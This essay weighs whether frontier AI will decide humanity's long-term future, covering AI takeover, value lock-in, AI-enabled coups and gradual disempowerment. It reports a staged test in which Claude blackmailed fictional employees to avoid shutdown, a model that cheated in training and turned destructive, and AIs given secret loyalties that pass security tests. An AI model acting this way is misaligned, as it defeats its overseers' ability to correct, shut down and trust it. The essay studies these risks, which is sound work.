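# Is Frontier AI a Species-Level Technology? The Arguments For and Against, and What They Imply for Open Development

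## What it means to call AI a species-level technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Some people who build or study these models think they are a species-level technology, one that affects humanity as a whole so deeply that its development decides humanity's long-term future. Others think AI is a major but ordinary technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and some suspect that calling it species-level mostly serves the companies selling it. Which view is right affects who should build the models, whether their makers should publish them, and how much say governments and the public should have. The central question is whether choices people make about AI now will change the long-term future, which is a narrower question than whether AI is important.

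*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frontier systems as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. By late 2026, that range is very wide. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so he is not a neutral source, but his remark about mathematics now looks too modest because AI systems have since solved some of the field's most famous open problems. Models also work as agents that carry out long jobs on a computer by themselves, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The companies want to go further. The Machine Intelligence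 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, summarizes their stated goal in *The Problem* (2024) as AI general enough to do anything a human can do.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Species-level" can mean at least four things, and people slide between them, sometimes within a single essay.

- Reach: AI affects everyone.
- Decisiveness: AI decides humanity's long-term future.
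- Rivalry: AI may become a species of its own, in competition with ours.
- Ownership: AI should belong to everyone, or at least answer to everyone.

The claim about reach is the easiest to accept. Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads through most of the economy and prompts many further inventions, as electricity did. People who regard AI as a normal technology can accept that it belongs in this class. Andy Konwinski's July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares AI with railroads, telecommunications, oil, electricity and the internet. All of these changed who could take part in the economy and who accumulated power. But none of them is a rival species, and the date of their invention probably did not decide anything in the very long run. If engineers had learned to generate electricity fifty years later, people in the year 5000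 would probably still have it. Billions of people also depend on privately owned phone networks, and most of them do not conclude that the public must own the network.

To call AI decisive is to claim that the future would have gone differently without it, and that could be true even if AI never rebels. Amodei lists five kinds of danger from AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He separates the risk that AI acts on its own hostile goals from the risk that a dictator or rogue company uses perfectly obedient AI to gain power over the whole world. Obedient AI could have just as lasting an effect on the future. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill others than about AI wiping out humanity, though he does not say that such oppression would last forever.

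AI could decide the long-term future without affecting everyone, but only in a limited sense. Extinction affects everyone by definition. But a lasting political order could start with a change that most living people never notice, such as a change to the rules a government's AI systems use to select their successors, and the effects could fall mainly on people born centuries later.

Elad Gil, a technology investor, explains how AI could become a rival to humanity by separating "technology level" risk from "species level" risk. Technology-level risk covers harm from people using AI as a tool and from the tool misbehaving, up to and including a pandemic from a virus that AI helped to design. Gil thinks humanity would survive all of that, because in the worst case people could shut down every data centre and start again. Species-level risk would arise after one or two further breakthroughs.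 The first is AI systems that write and copy improved versions of themselves, so that natural selection favours the copies that grab the most computing power and energy. The second is robotics advanced enough for AI to hold and defend physical things, which Gil suspects might be enough by itself. Humans would then have to negotiate with AIs over a lithium mine, as one species with another, instead of telling them what to do as an owner does with a tool.

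Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, uses the same image for nearly the opposite purpose. Quartz reported that at the 2024 TED conference he suggested thinking of AI as "a new kind of digital species" as a way to contain the technology and keep human agency at its centre. Microsoft AI's page for the talk, *What is AI anyway?*, presents the phrase as a metaphor. The talk is therefore poor evidence that the industry expects AI to become a rival to humans.

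AI could also be a rival species without being decisive, or the reverse. Gil allows that the two species might trade and cooperate while resources are plentiful, and if people kept containing self-copying programs, as they have more or less contained computer worms, a digital species could exist without settling anything. The best-known story of AI takeover, by contrast, involves no species in Gil's sense. In the lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist sceptical of the whole idea, criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Wilks objects that Bostrom imagines a single system with permanent goals and no evolutionary adaptation, when fixed goals would be close to fatal for a living species. Whether or not the objection succeeds, it shows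 that Bostrom's danger comes from capability combined with fixed goals, while Gil's comes from selection among many competing copies, so evidence against one is not automatically evidence against the other.

Who should own AI is a question about what ought to happen, so a forecast alone cannot settle it. Konwinski asks who gets access to AI, who gets to build it and who gets to decide. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a product's answers when users appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. The same objection could be made to a telephone company, and his appeal to democracy's distrust of concentrated power would still apply if AI turned out to be about as important as the telephone.

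The demand that AI "belong to everyone" is different from the demand that it "answer to everyone". Open development serves the first. It is AI research done in public, with papers, code, data and often the models available to all. It often involves open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix their behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. Joint control serves the second demand. It means that many states, or the public, govern AI, whether or not anyone releases the models. Arguably, no one should own a hydrogen bomb, but everyone should have a say in how hydrogen bombs are governed. Whether the same is true of frontier AI depends partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow.

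### How the framing developed

Rivalry is the oldest of the four. In 1863 Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, suggested in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were a kind of mechanical life and might one day supplant humans as the dominant species. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, described a milder harm, to humanity's standing, in *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk on the BBC's Third Programme. He said that even if people stayed in charge of thinking machines, perhaps by cutting their electricity when it mattered, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". That same year he also said he expected machines to take control at some stage, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments.

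The most famous appeal to humanity as a species was about nuclear war. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) led to the Pugwash conferences of scientists on disarmament. Its eleven signatories wrote as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", and asked readers to set aside their feelings about Communism and think of themselves as members of a biological species. *Standing against "Universal Death"*, from the National WWII Museum, describes this as an appeal to a sort of species consciousness. The appeal was practical, because the signatories wanted a hearing in both East and West.

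The signatories also distinguished horrifying disasters from which humanity could recover from those that would end it, a distinction that still matters in the argument about AI. They thought the public pictured nuclear war as the obliteration of cities. But if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover within a few centuries, and the signatories counted this among "the minor disasters". Fallout from many hydrogen bombs, however, might end the human race. They favoured an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as a first step, but doubted that it would survive the outbreak of war.

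Ten years later, the British statistician I. J. Good applied the argument to AI. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. In his central argument, which Gizmodo quotes, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". The term now refers to a period in which AI improves AI so fast that decades of progress fit into years or months. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

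People who repeat that line often drop Good's proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Leaving it out turns a statement about a choice that could go either way into a prediction that humans will no longer need to invent anything.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built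 the atomic bomb. The statement is deliberately short, so people could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 50, whether they expected a rogue AI or a human misusing an obedient one, and whatever remedy they favoured. It is therefore good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but very weak evidence for any more specific claim.

Some have since become more specific. Franzen reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where Coxon had also worked, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade.

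The history of the term "species-level" has less to do with extinction. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, launched the Laude Institute in June 2025 with a pledge of $100 million to support researchers. In his launch post, *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now* (2025), he promised to fund laboratories that tackle "species-level challenges", including scientific discovery, civic discourse, healthcare and workforce reskilling. David Patterson, who leads that programme, later announced its first grants on the institute's site and referred to "what Andy likes to call 'species-level' problems". One grant went to a team bringing AI weather forecasts to farmers in poor regions, and another to a team building a virtual teacher of skilled trades. In these uses, "species-level" describes problems that AI might help to solve, so a person could support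 every project without believing that AI itself will determine anything about the far future.

By July 2026, Konwinski was using a similar expression for dangers. He wrote that if advanced AI could create "species-scale risks", more of the best researchers should be working to understand them. The same essay also compares AI with railroads and asks who gets to decide, so it covers reach, decisiveness and ownership within a few pages. It is unclear who coined the phrase "species-level technology". Patterson's remark shows only that Konwinski is fond of it, and Gil uses "species level" for something else.

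### Existential risk, lock-in and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People could survive and still lose that potential, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever remove. Such a tyranny would be a case of lock-in, in which a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Lock-in can also be good, as a permanent end to slavery would be. People worry that whoever locks in a set of values may choose the wrong ones.

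Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Concern about existential risk doesn't depend on it, although longtermists have done much of the thinking about such risk and critics sometimes treat the two as inseparable. Whether AI will decide the long-term future is a very hard question of fact, and someone can answer yes while caring mostly about people alive today. Hubinger's estimate concerns the next decade, so the people who would die are alive now. The 1955 manifesto called "mankind" too vague and abstract a word to move anyone, and stressed the danger to readers, their children and their grandchildren. Longtermism matters more for the slower outcomes, where the harm or benefit per century may be modest and nearly all of the stakes depend on how many centuries it lasts.

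*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) starts from a line by the philosopher Derek Parfit: "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. Konwinski's launch post perhaps accidentally echoes this when it says that computer scientists stand at a "hinge moment". A turning point for a profession is much smaller than a turning point for history, and we need a test to tell them apart.

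### Significance, persistence and contingency

The prominent longtermist philosopher William MacAskill breaks long-term importance into three factors. Significance is the value a state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long that state of affairs lasts. Contingency is the degree to which it would not have come about anyway. Their product is the difference an event or choice makes.

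MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give exact definitions. Take some feature of the world, such as a technology in use, and an event that affects it. Let V be the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and T the time for which the feature lasts. Let ΔV and ΔT be the amounts by which the event changes V and T, compared with what would have happened without it. Then:

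Significance = ΔV / ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT / T

The product of these is ΔV, because ΔT and T cancel. Contingency is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event makes no difference to how long the feature lasts.

Suppose an invention produces 10 units of value a century and people use it for 1,000 centuries, for a total of 10,000 units. Suppose also that if its inventor had failed, somebody else would have succeeded a century later, and people would have stopped using it on the same date. The inventor then added one of the 1,000 centuries of use, so contingency is 1/1,000 and the value the inventor added is 10 × 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 units.

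Suppose a political settlement is worth only 1 unit a century and also lasts 1,000 centuries, but would never have happened otherwise. Its contingency is 1, so the difference it makes is 1 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 units. The invention contributes ten times as much value as the settlement, but the inventor's success makes only a hundredth of the difference. A technology can therefore be very valuable even if its inventor's success changes little.

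The fixed end date matters here because, if the invention would have lasted 1,000 centuries whenever it began, the delay would only shift those centuries. At a constant 10 units a century, the inventor would then have made no difference.

Significance can also be misread. It is the feature's average value over the extra time that the event brings about, which can differ from its average value over all the time it is present. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a feature that would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event, it is present only in the middle two periods; with the event, it is present in all four. The extra periods are worth 1 and 8, so significance is their average, 4.5, although the feature averages 3 units a period without the event and 3.75 with it. Persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2, so the product is 9, the total value of the extra periods.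 Applied to AI, anyone who says it is vital to have AI sooner has to value the extra years themselves, rather than use AI's average benefit over all of history.

Nobody knows the real values, so in practice people use expected values, weighting each outcome by its probability. If human survival is worth 10 units a century for 1,000 centuries, an action that lowers the chance of extinction today by one percentage point adds 100 units of expected value, ten times what the early invention added. This is why people who think AI is unlikely to cause extinction may still care a great deal about the risk.

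MacAskill and colleagues warn, however, that the expected difference is generally not the product of the three separate expectations. Suppose a regime worth 1 unit a century is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first lasts 1,000 centuries but was coming anyway, and the second lasts 10 centuries and depends wholly on a choice made today. The choice is worth nothing in the first case and 10 units in the second, so its expected value is 5 units. Multiplying average persistence (505 centuries) by average contingency (one half) would give about 250 units, about fifty times the correct value. This mistake is easy to make with AI, because the longest-lasting outcomes may be the ones that competition would produce regardless of what any one company or state did.

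These units are invented, and MacAskill and colleagues offer the framework only as a heuristic. They think rough estimates can still help, because some events differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

For AI, the more serious difficulty is deciding which event to assess. The definitions above measure contingency by duration. If advanced AI will arrive at about the same date whatever anyone does, ΔT is zero and significance becomes zero divided by zero, even if people can still influence how well it goes. MacAskill and colleagues sketch an alternative in which significance is the average value, V / T, and contingency is ΔV / V. Suppose AI is worth 10 units a century for 1,000 centuries if nobody prepares for it, and 11 if governments first agree on good rules. The agreement raises the total from 10,000 units to 11,000, so contingency is 1/11. Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency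 gives 11 × 1,000 × 1/11 = 1,000 units, the same difference as the political settlement made.

Amodei and Konwinski disagree about a good deal, but they roughly agree that a technology's outcome isn't fixed in advance. Amodei calls the passage to powerful AI inevitable but thinks its outcome is not. Konwinski points out that the internet's openness was never inevitable and credits it to decisions by specific people, such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee. If Amodei is right that AI is coming regardless, a company that builds it a few months before its rivals changes very little in the long run, unless something lasting is decided in those months.

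## The case that AI will decide humanity's long-term future

People who think AI will decide humanity's long-term future describe four main ways this could happen. AIs could take control from humans. Somebody could use AI to fix a set of values in place for millions of years. A small group could seize power because AI meant it no longer needed anyone else's cooperation. Or people could gradually give up control without anyone seizing it. Readers can reject one of these arguments and accept the rest, although the one about a small group seizing power draws heavily on the one about fixing values.

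### How AI differs from electricity

AI can make decisions and act on them, whereas people decide what to use electricity for, such as lighting a hospital or running an electric fence. Amodei defines "powerful AI" partly by its ability to complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks as a capable employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. It could order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. He expects it to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

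AI can also replace human judgement, and the need for that judgement has always limited other technologies. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that AI increasingly makes these judgements too.

Amodei uses the history of farming to explain why the generality of AI matters. About 250 years ago, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms. While machines did only part of the work, they made each farmer more productive, and wages rose. Once machines did nearly all of it, people moved to factory jobs and later to office jobs. They could do so because farm machines couldn't do those jobs. An AI that matches the general abilities of humans would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared.

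Governments have needed human judgement too. A tank needs a crew, and the crew can refuse to fire on a crowd. This safeguard often fails, but every society so far has had it, because no army or tax office could run without people.

Both differences are matters of degree and depend on what people allow. A company can give an AI agent free use of its bank account or make it ask before every payment. People who regard AI as a normal technology consider that choice very important, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to take much of it away.

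### Replacement

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines substantially more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are still much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do with their forests, and most of the people clearing those forests aren't hostile to gorillas.

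The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, turned the same worry into an explicit argument. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Ngo calls his case the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In Ngo's conclusion the premises are roughly these:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
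2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, their goals will conflict with what humans want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo expects AIs to gain control through intelligence because humans did. Intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and AIs would eventually do both better. He expects AIs to develop large-scale goals because many training environments reward them for pursuing goals, and some of those goals will grow in scope. An AI that learned to keep one shop profitable for a week might start to treat competitors and regulators as obstacles if it had a bigger budget and ten years to run. He expects the goals to be wrong because human desires are complicated and developers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

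AIs might also seek power even if nobody meant to train them to. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any task, from writing an app to designing a drug. An AI trained on enough tasks might learn to acquire power whatever the task.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a shorter version: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He likes the intuition but warns that it is "very far from airtight logic". One gap is that gorillas did not design us, whereas developers choose what an AI trains on, test it before release, and can delete it if they dislike the result.

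The weakest premise is that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own. Ngo is least confident about it too, and worries that his reasoning about AI goals relies too much on a comparison with humans. Amodei thinks people who call AI takeover inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his company's experience, models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal but pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these.

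He still holds a weaker version of the worry. Models behave strangely for many reasons, some of that behaviour will be persistent and coherent, and some of it will be destructive. An AI might take a moral idea to an extreme, for example, or conclude that it is inside a video game where the aim is to defeat all the other players. In a staged test, Anthropic's researchers told its model Claude that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments.

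It is encouraging that one change of instructions could have such a large effect. But it also suggests that there are many similar traps nobody has found yet, and a developer might find some only after an AI has become powerful enough to hide its behaviour.

Amodei doubts that many AIs could keep each other in check the way people do. AI companies use similar training methods, and most AIs may descend from a handful of base models, so they could all go wrong in the same way at the same time. This makes the danger more serious, but also means that how a few companies train their models over the next few years could make a very large difference.

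### Lock-in

Regimes run by humans have trouble staying the same because founders die, their successors want different things, officials reinterpret the rules, and outsiders eventually invade. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove nearly all of these causes of change. They think AI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

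Their argument has three steps, and it needs a fourth premise before it tells us anything about what will actually happen:

1. Digital systems can store a detailed set of values with practically no errors.
2. AIs can apply those values to new situations without drifting away from them.
3. An institution made up of such AIs could defeat or outlast every threat to it.
4. Somebody will set up an institution of this kind.

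The storage step is the easiest to defend. Suppose that a computer holds nine copies of a file that is a trillion bits long. Once a day it compares the copies and corrects any bit that disagrees with the majority. Suppose also that each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong on any given day. The file then suffers a permanent error only if at least five of the nine copies of the same bit go wrong on the same day. For one bit on one day, the chance of this is about:

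126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸

(There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine.) A million years contains about 3.65 × 10⁸ days, and the file has 10¹² bits, so the chance of any permanent error in that time is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million. The figures are invented, but they show how quickly extra copies reduce the risk. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or a software bug could damage all of them at once.

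Somebody has to apply a stored text to cases that its founders never imagined, and judges can change what a constitution means over two centuries even if its words stay the same. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing minds as well as texts. The institution could keep a copy of an AI that understands what the founders meant or, if the technology allows it, a detailed computer emulation of a founder's brain. Unlike a human judge, this mind could be restored to its original state for each new question. The institution would start a fresh copy to answer the question and switch it off before it had time to change its mind. It could also put the question to many copies and investigate any that disagreed.

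The institution would also have to enforce its decisions. AIs could staff its police and army, and they would not age or need to be replaced by successors with different ideas. Copies in many places would protect it from earthquakes and sabotage. If it started with no military rivals and watched for new ones, very little could end it except a natural catastrophe that overwhelmed its defences or an encounter with aliens.

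All of this assumes that AIs reliably do what their designers intend. If they don't, lock-in is still possible, but the values that last might be the AI's. An AI that took control from humans could use the same methods to preserve its own goals.

The weakest premise is that somebody will set up such an institution. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his own case that this century may be the most important one. He called his coverage of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had linked to, later co-wrote one.

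The report gives much better evidence that lock-in is possible than that it is likely. Lock-in would require one group to win, or most of the great powers to agree, and they would then have to give up the option of changing their minds, which many people would refuse to do. But a government might bind itself because it feared its own successors, and it could do so on only some questions. A permanent rule about who owns the resources of space, for example, could matter enormously even if everything else stayed open.

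### Concentrated power

Dictators need a lot of help. Amodei thinks current autocracies can be only so repressive because humans have to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane humans are willing to be. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what could happen once a ruler no longer needs that help. Their case, extended to the long-term future, goes like this:

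1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power today needs the cooperation of many people, who sometimes refuse.
2. AI will become able to do the work of those people, including soldiers, officials and engineers.
3. A small group could control enough of this AI to take over a government, even in an established democracy.
4. The regime that followed would last, and it would control or shape most of the world.

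Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group might get that control. Most straightforwardly, a head of state or a general could replace human staff with AIs loyal to one person. More subtly, someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass every security test and then help with a coup once deployed. If AIs do most of the work of building new AIs, they could also pass that loyalty on to later models. Finally, a few people inside a company or a government might have sole access to a new system, and could use its skill in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy before anyone else had a comparable one.

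They would not need to replace a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters stopped other forces from intervening.

Amodei worries most about four tools: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that could read all the world's electronic communications, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He thinks the Chinese Communist Party is the most serious danger, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to include because he runs one.

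He also considers why the threat might be smaller than it looks. Nuclear weapons might deter a would-be world ruler, but AI could find the submarines that carry them, or help take over a country so quietly that there was never a clear moment to threaten retaliation. Other countries could build defences, but he thinks these would work only if their AI were about as good as the attacker's. The leader in AI might be hard to catch, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. A balance of power between countries would not protect the people inside them, since the world could end up divided among several autocracies that repress their own populations but cannot conquer each other.

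The weakest premise is that the regime would last. Most coups decided nothing about the distant future, because the regimes they created eventually fell. To make their rule permanent, the plotters would need something like the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, and they would also have to deal with every rival country.

The premise that AI makes a coup easier is also open to doubt, because it depends on how people design the AI. AIs, like soldiers, could disobey an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues want companies and governments to train AIs to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If all these measures worked, an army of AIs might be harder to turn against its own country than a human army, but without them it might be far easier. The plotters would also have to trust their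 AIs completely, with few humans left to check on them, so a coup could give the AIs an opportunity to take power themselves.

### Gradual handover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without a coup, a rebellion or any sudden jump in what AI can do. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
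2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI does that work, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something that harms humans, AIs will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. When people lose influence over one system, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others.
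6. This would probably end with humans unable to command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way.

The economy is the clearest example. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American GDP, and for over a century around 60 percent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, the money goes elsewhere and businesses no longer have a reason to produce things for humans.

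Competition could push companies to hand decisions to AI even if none of them wants that outcome. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a firm that doesn't, and may go out of business. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with even less reason to hire humans.

Rising wages would not be good evidence that all is well. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. They also expect that GDP could grow rapidly throughout, even if AIs eventually spent nearly all of it on projects that don't benefit humans.

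States might change in a similar way. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave in the same way, and an AI police force could allow it to stop protests before they began.

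Culture has always needed living people to spread it, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. The worry is that AIs could keep such an ideology going without any human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI and give the money to everyone, would move the problem somewhere else, because citizens would depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them. They propose several ways to slow the process, such as measuring how many major corporate decisions AIs make, but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

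Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In the milder one, humans are comfortable but have little say. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. In the worse one, AIs outbid humans for land and energy, and people can no longer afford to live.

The weakest premise is that people would let this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that scenarios of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, where feedback only makes things worse. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

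This is a good objection, but it does not settle the matter. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether humans would notice the handover and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that any country that held back would fall behind its rivals. Resistance would also have to come early, because a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers. Jedlička himself thinks that people who expect AI to take over might start serious conflicts before it is able to. He compares their fear to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail make it fail. His criticism is therefore a reason to think a smooth, unnoticed handover is less likely, but it tells us less about whether AI will turn out to be decisive.

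People might also hand over power on purpose. In a Time opinion piece, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) wrote that the world is approaching a point where key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines.

A rule that AI may carry out tasks but never govern may do little to prevent a gradual handover. A welfare office might let AI decide one claim, then a thousand, and then all of them, and each decision would look like a task. AI would then govern the welfare system in practice, even though nobody had voted to let it.

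### A far better future

If AI can make the future permanently worse, it may also be able to make it permanently better. In that case, AI would decide humanity's long-term future even if humanity were never in danger of extinction.

In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving but, if it survives, will achieve only 10 percent of the value it could. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of the best possible. Making survival certain, with nothing else changed, would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Achieving the best possible future whenever humanity survives, with the same risk of extinction, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. On these numbers, the second change gains 36 times as much as the first. Someone who thinks humanity is already on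 course for something close to the best possible future would instead find more to gain from preventing extinction.

Amodei hopes for a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade, with large advances in medicine. He thinks the economy might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, which would double it every four to seven years. Such progress would be very good for people alive now, but, as with electricity, getting its benefits early isn't enough to decide the long-term future.

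A hopeful case that AI will be decisive therefore has to involve a lasting change that might otherwise never happen. Amodei mentions one possibility, that people may come to see autocracy as unacceptable once AI makes it so much more dangerous, just as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution. But this is a hope about how people will respond, and he gives much more detailed reasons to expect AI to help autocrats.

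### Many lasting decisions at once

The four arguments above concern separate dangers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that an intelligence explosion would bring many of these dangers, and several others, at nearly the same time. They expect better AI to speed up technology in general and then industry, as robots build factories and more robots.

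To illustrate rapid AI-driven progress, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the last century's technological progress into a decade. If everything else had also sped up tenfold, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, and the 23 years between the first atomic bomb and the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been just over two.

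If AI made technology advance ten times faster, the rest of society would not speed up to match. People would still need to sleep, and parliaments would still need time to debate. An American presidential term would still last four years, but each president would face forty years' worth of new technology. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help, though how close it has come would have to be measured.

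MacAskill and Moorhouse list many problems that governments would have to handle in this period. Besides AI takeover, new weapons, concentrated power and lock-in, the list includes the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and the effect of AI on people's ability to work out what is true. Decisions about some of these problems could be very hard to reverse. For example, if the first company to reach distant asteroids could keep whatever resources it found, it might become too rich for anyone to take those resources back.

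MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't leave all these problems to a superintelligent AI that we can trust. They agree that some can wait for such an AI, which would presumably be better than we are at subjects like space law. But other problems will arise before it exists, including the problem of making it trustworthy. Some opportunities will also close early. Countries may agree to share the resources of space while nobody knows who will get there first, but the winner will have much less reason to agree afterwards. The first laws about digital minds may set a precedent for later ones. And some preparations, such as setting up a new international institution, take years.

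The weakest step in this argument is the inference that because many decisions will be made, they will last. The victors of the First World War redrew much of the map of Europe in a couple of years, and a good part of their settlement was gone within twenty-five. An intelligence explosion might produce a series of settlements like that, each undone by the next wave of technology. The argument is much stronger for decisions that give the winners the means to protect those decisions.

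### Amodei's argument for building it anyway

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. In it, he accepts some version of nearly every danger above, but he still thinks the odds of getting through are good and wants his company to build powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

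His main reason is that he doesn't think anyone can stop the development of powerful AI, or even slow it down very much. The recipe is simple, mostly the right data and a lot of computing power. If one company refused to build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as quickly, and if every democracy stopped, the autocracies would carry on. On this view, people can still influence who builds it first and how carefully.

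Amodei therefore wants democracies to deny China the advanced chips and chip-making machines it needs. He thinks this would give democracies a lead of a few years, and that they could use part of it to build AI more slowly and safely. Companies in democracies would compete under common rules, starting with laws that require them to disclose risks and how they test their models. Stricter laws would follow if evidence of danger became stronger.

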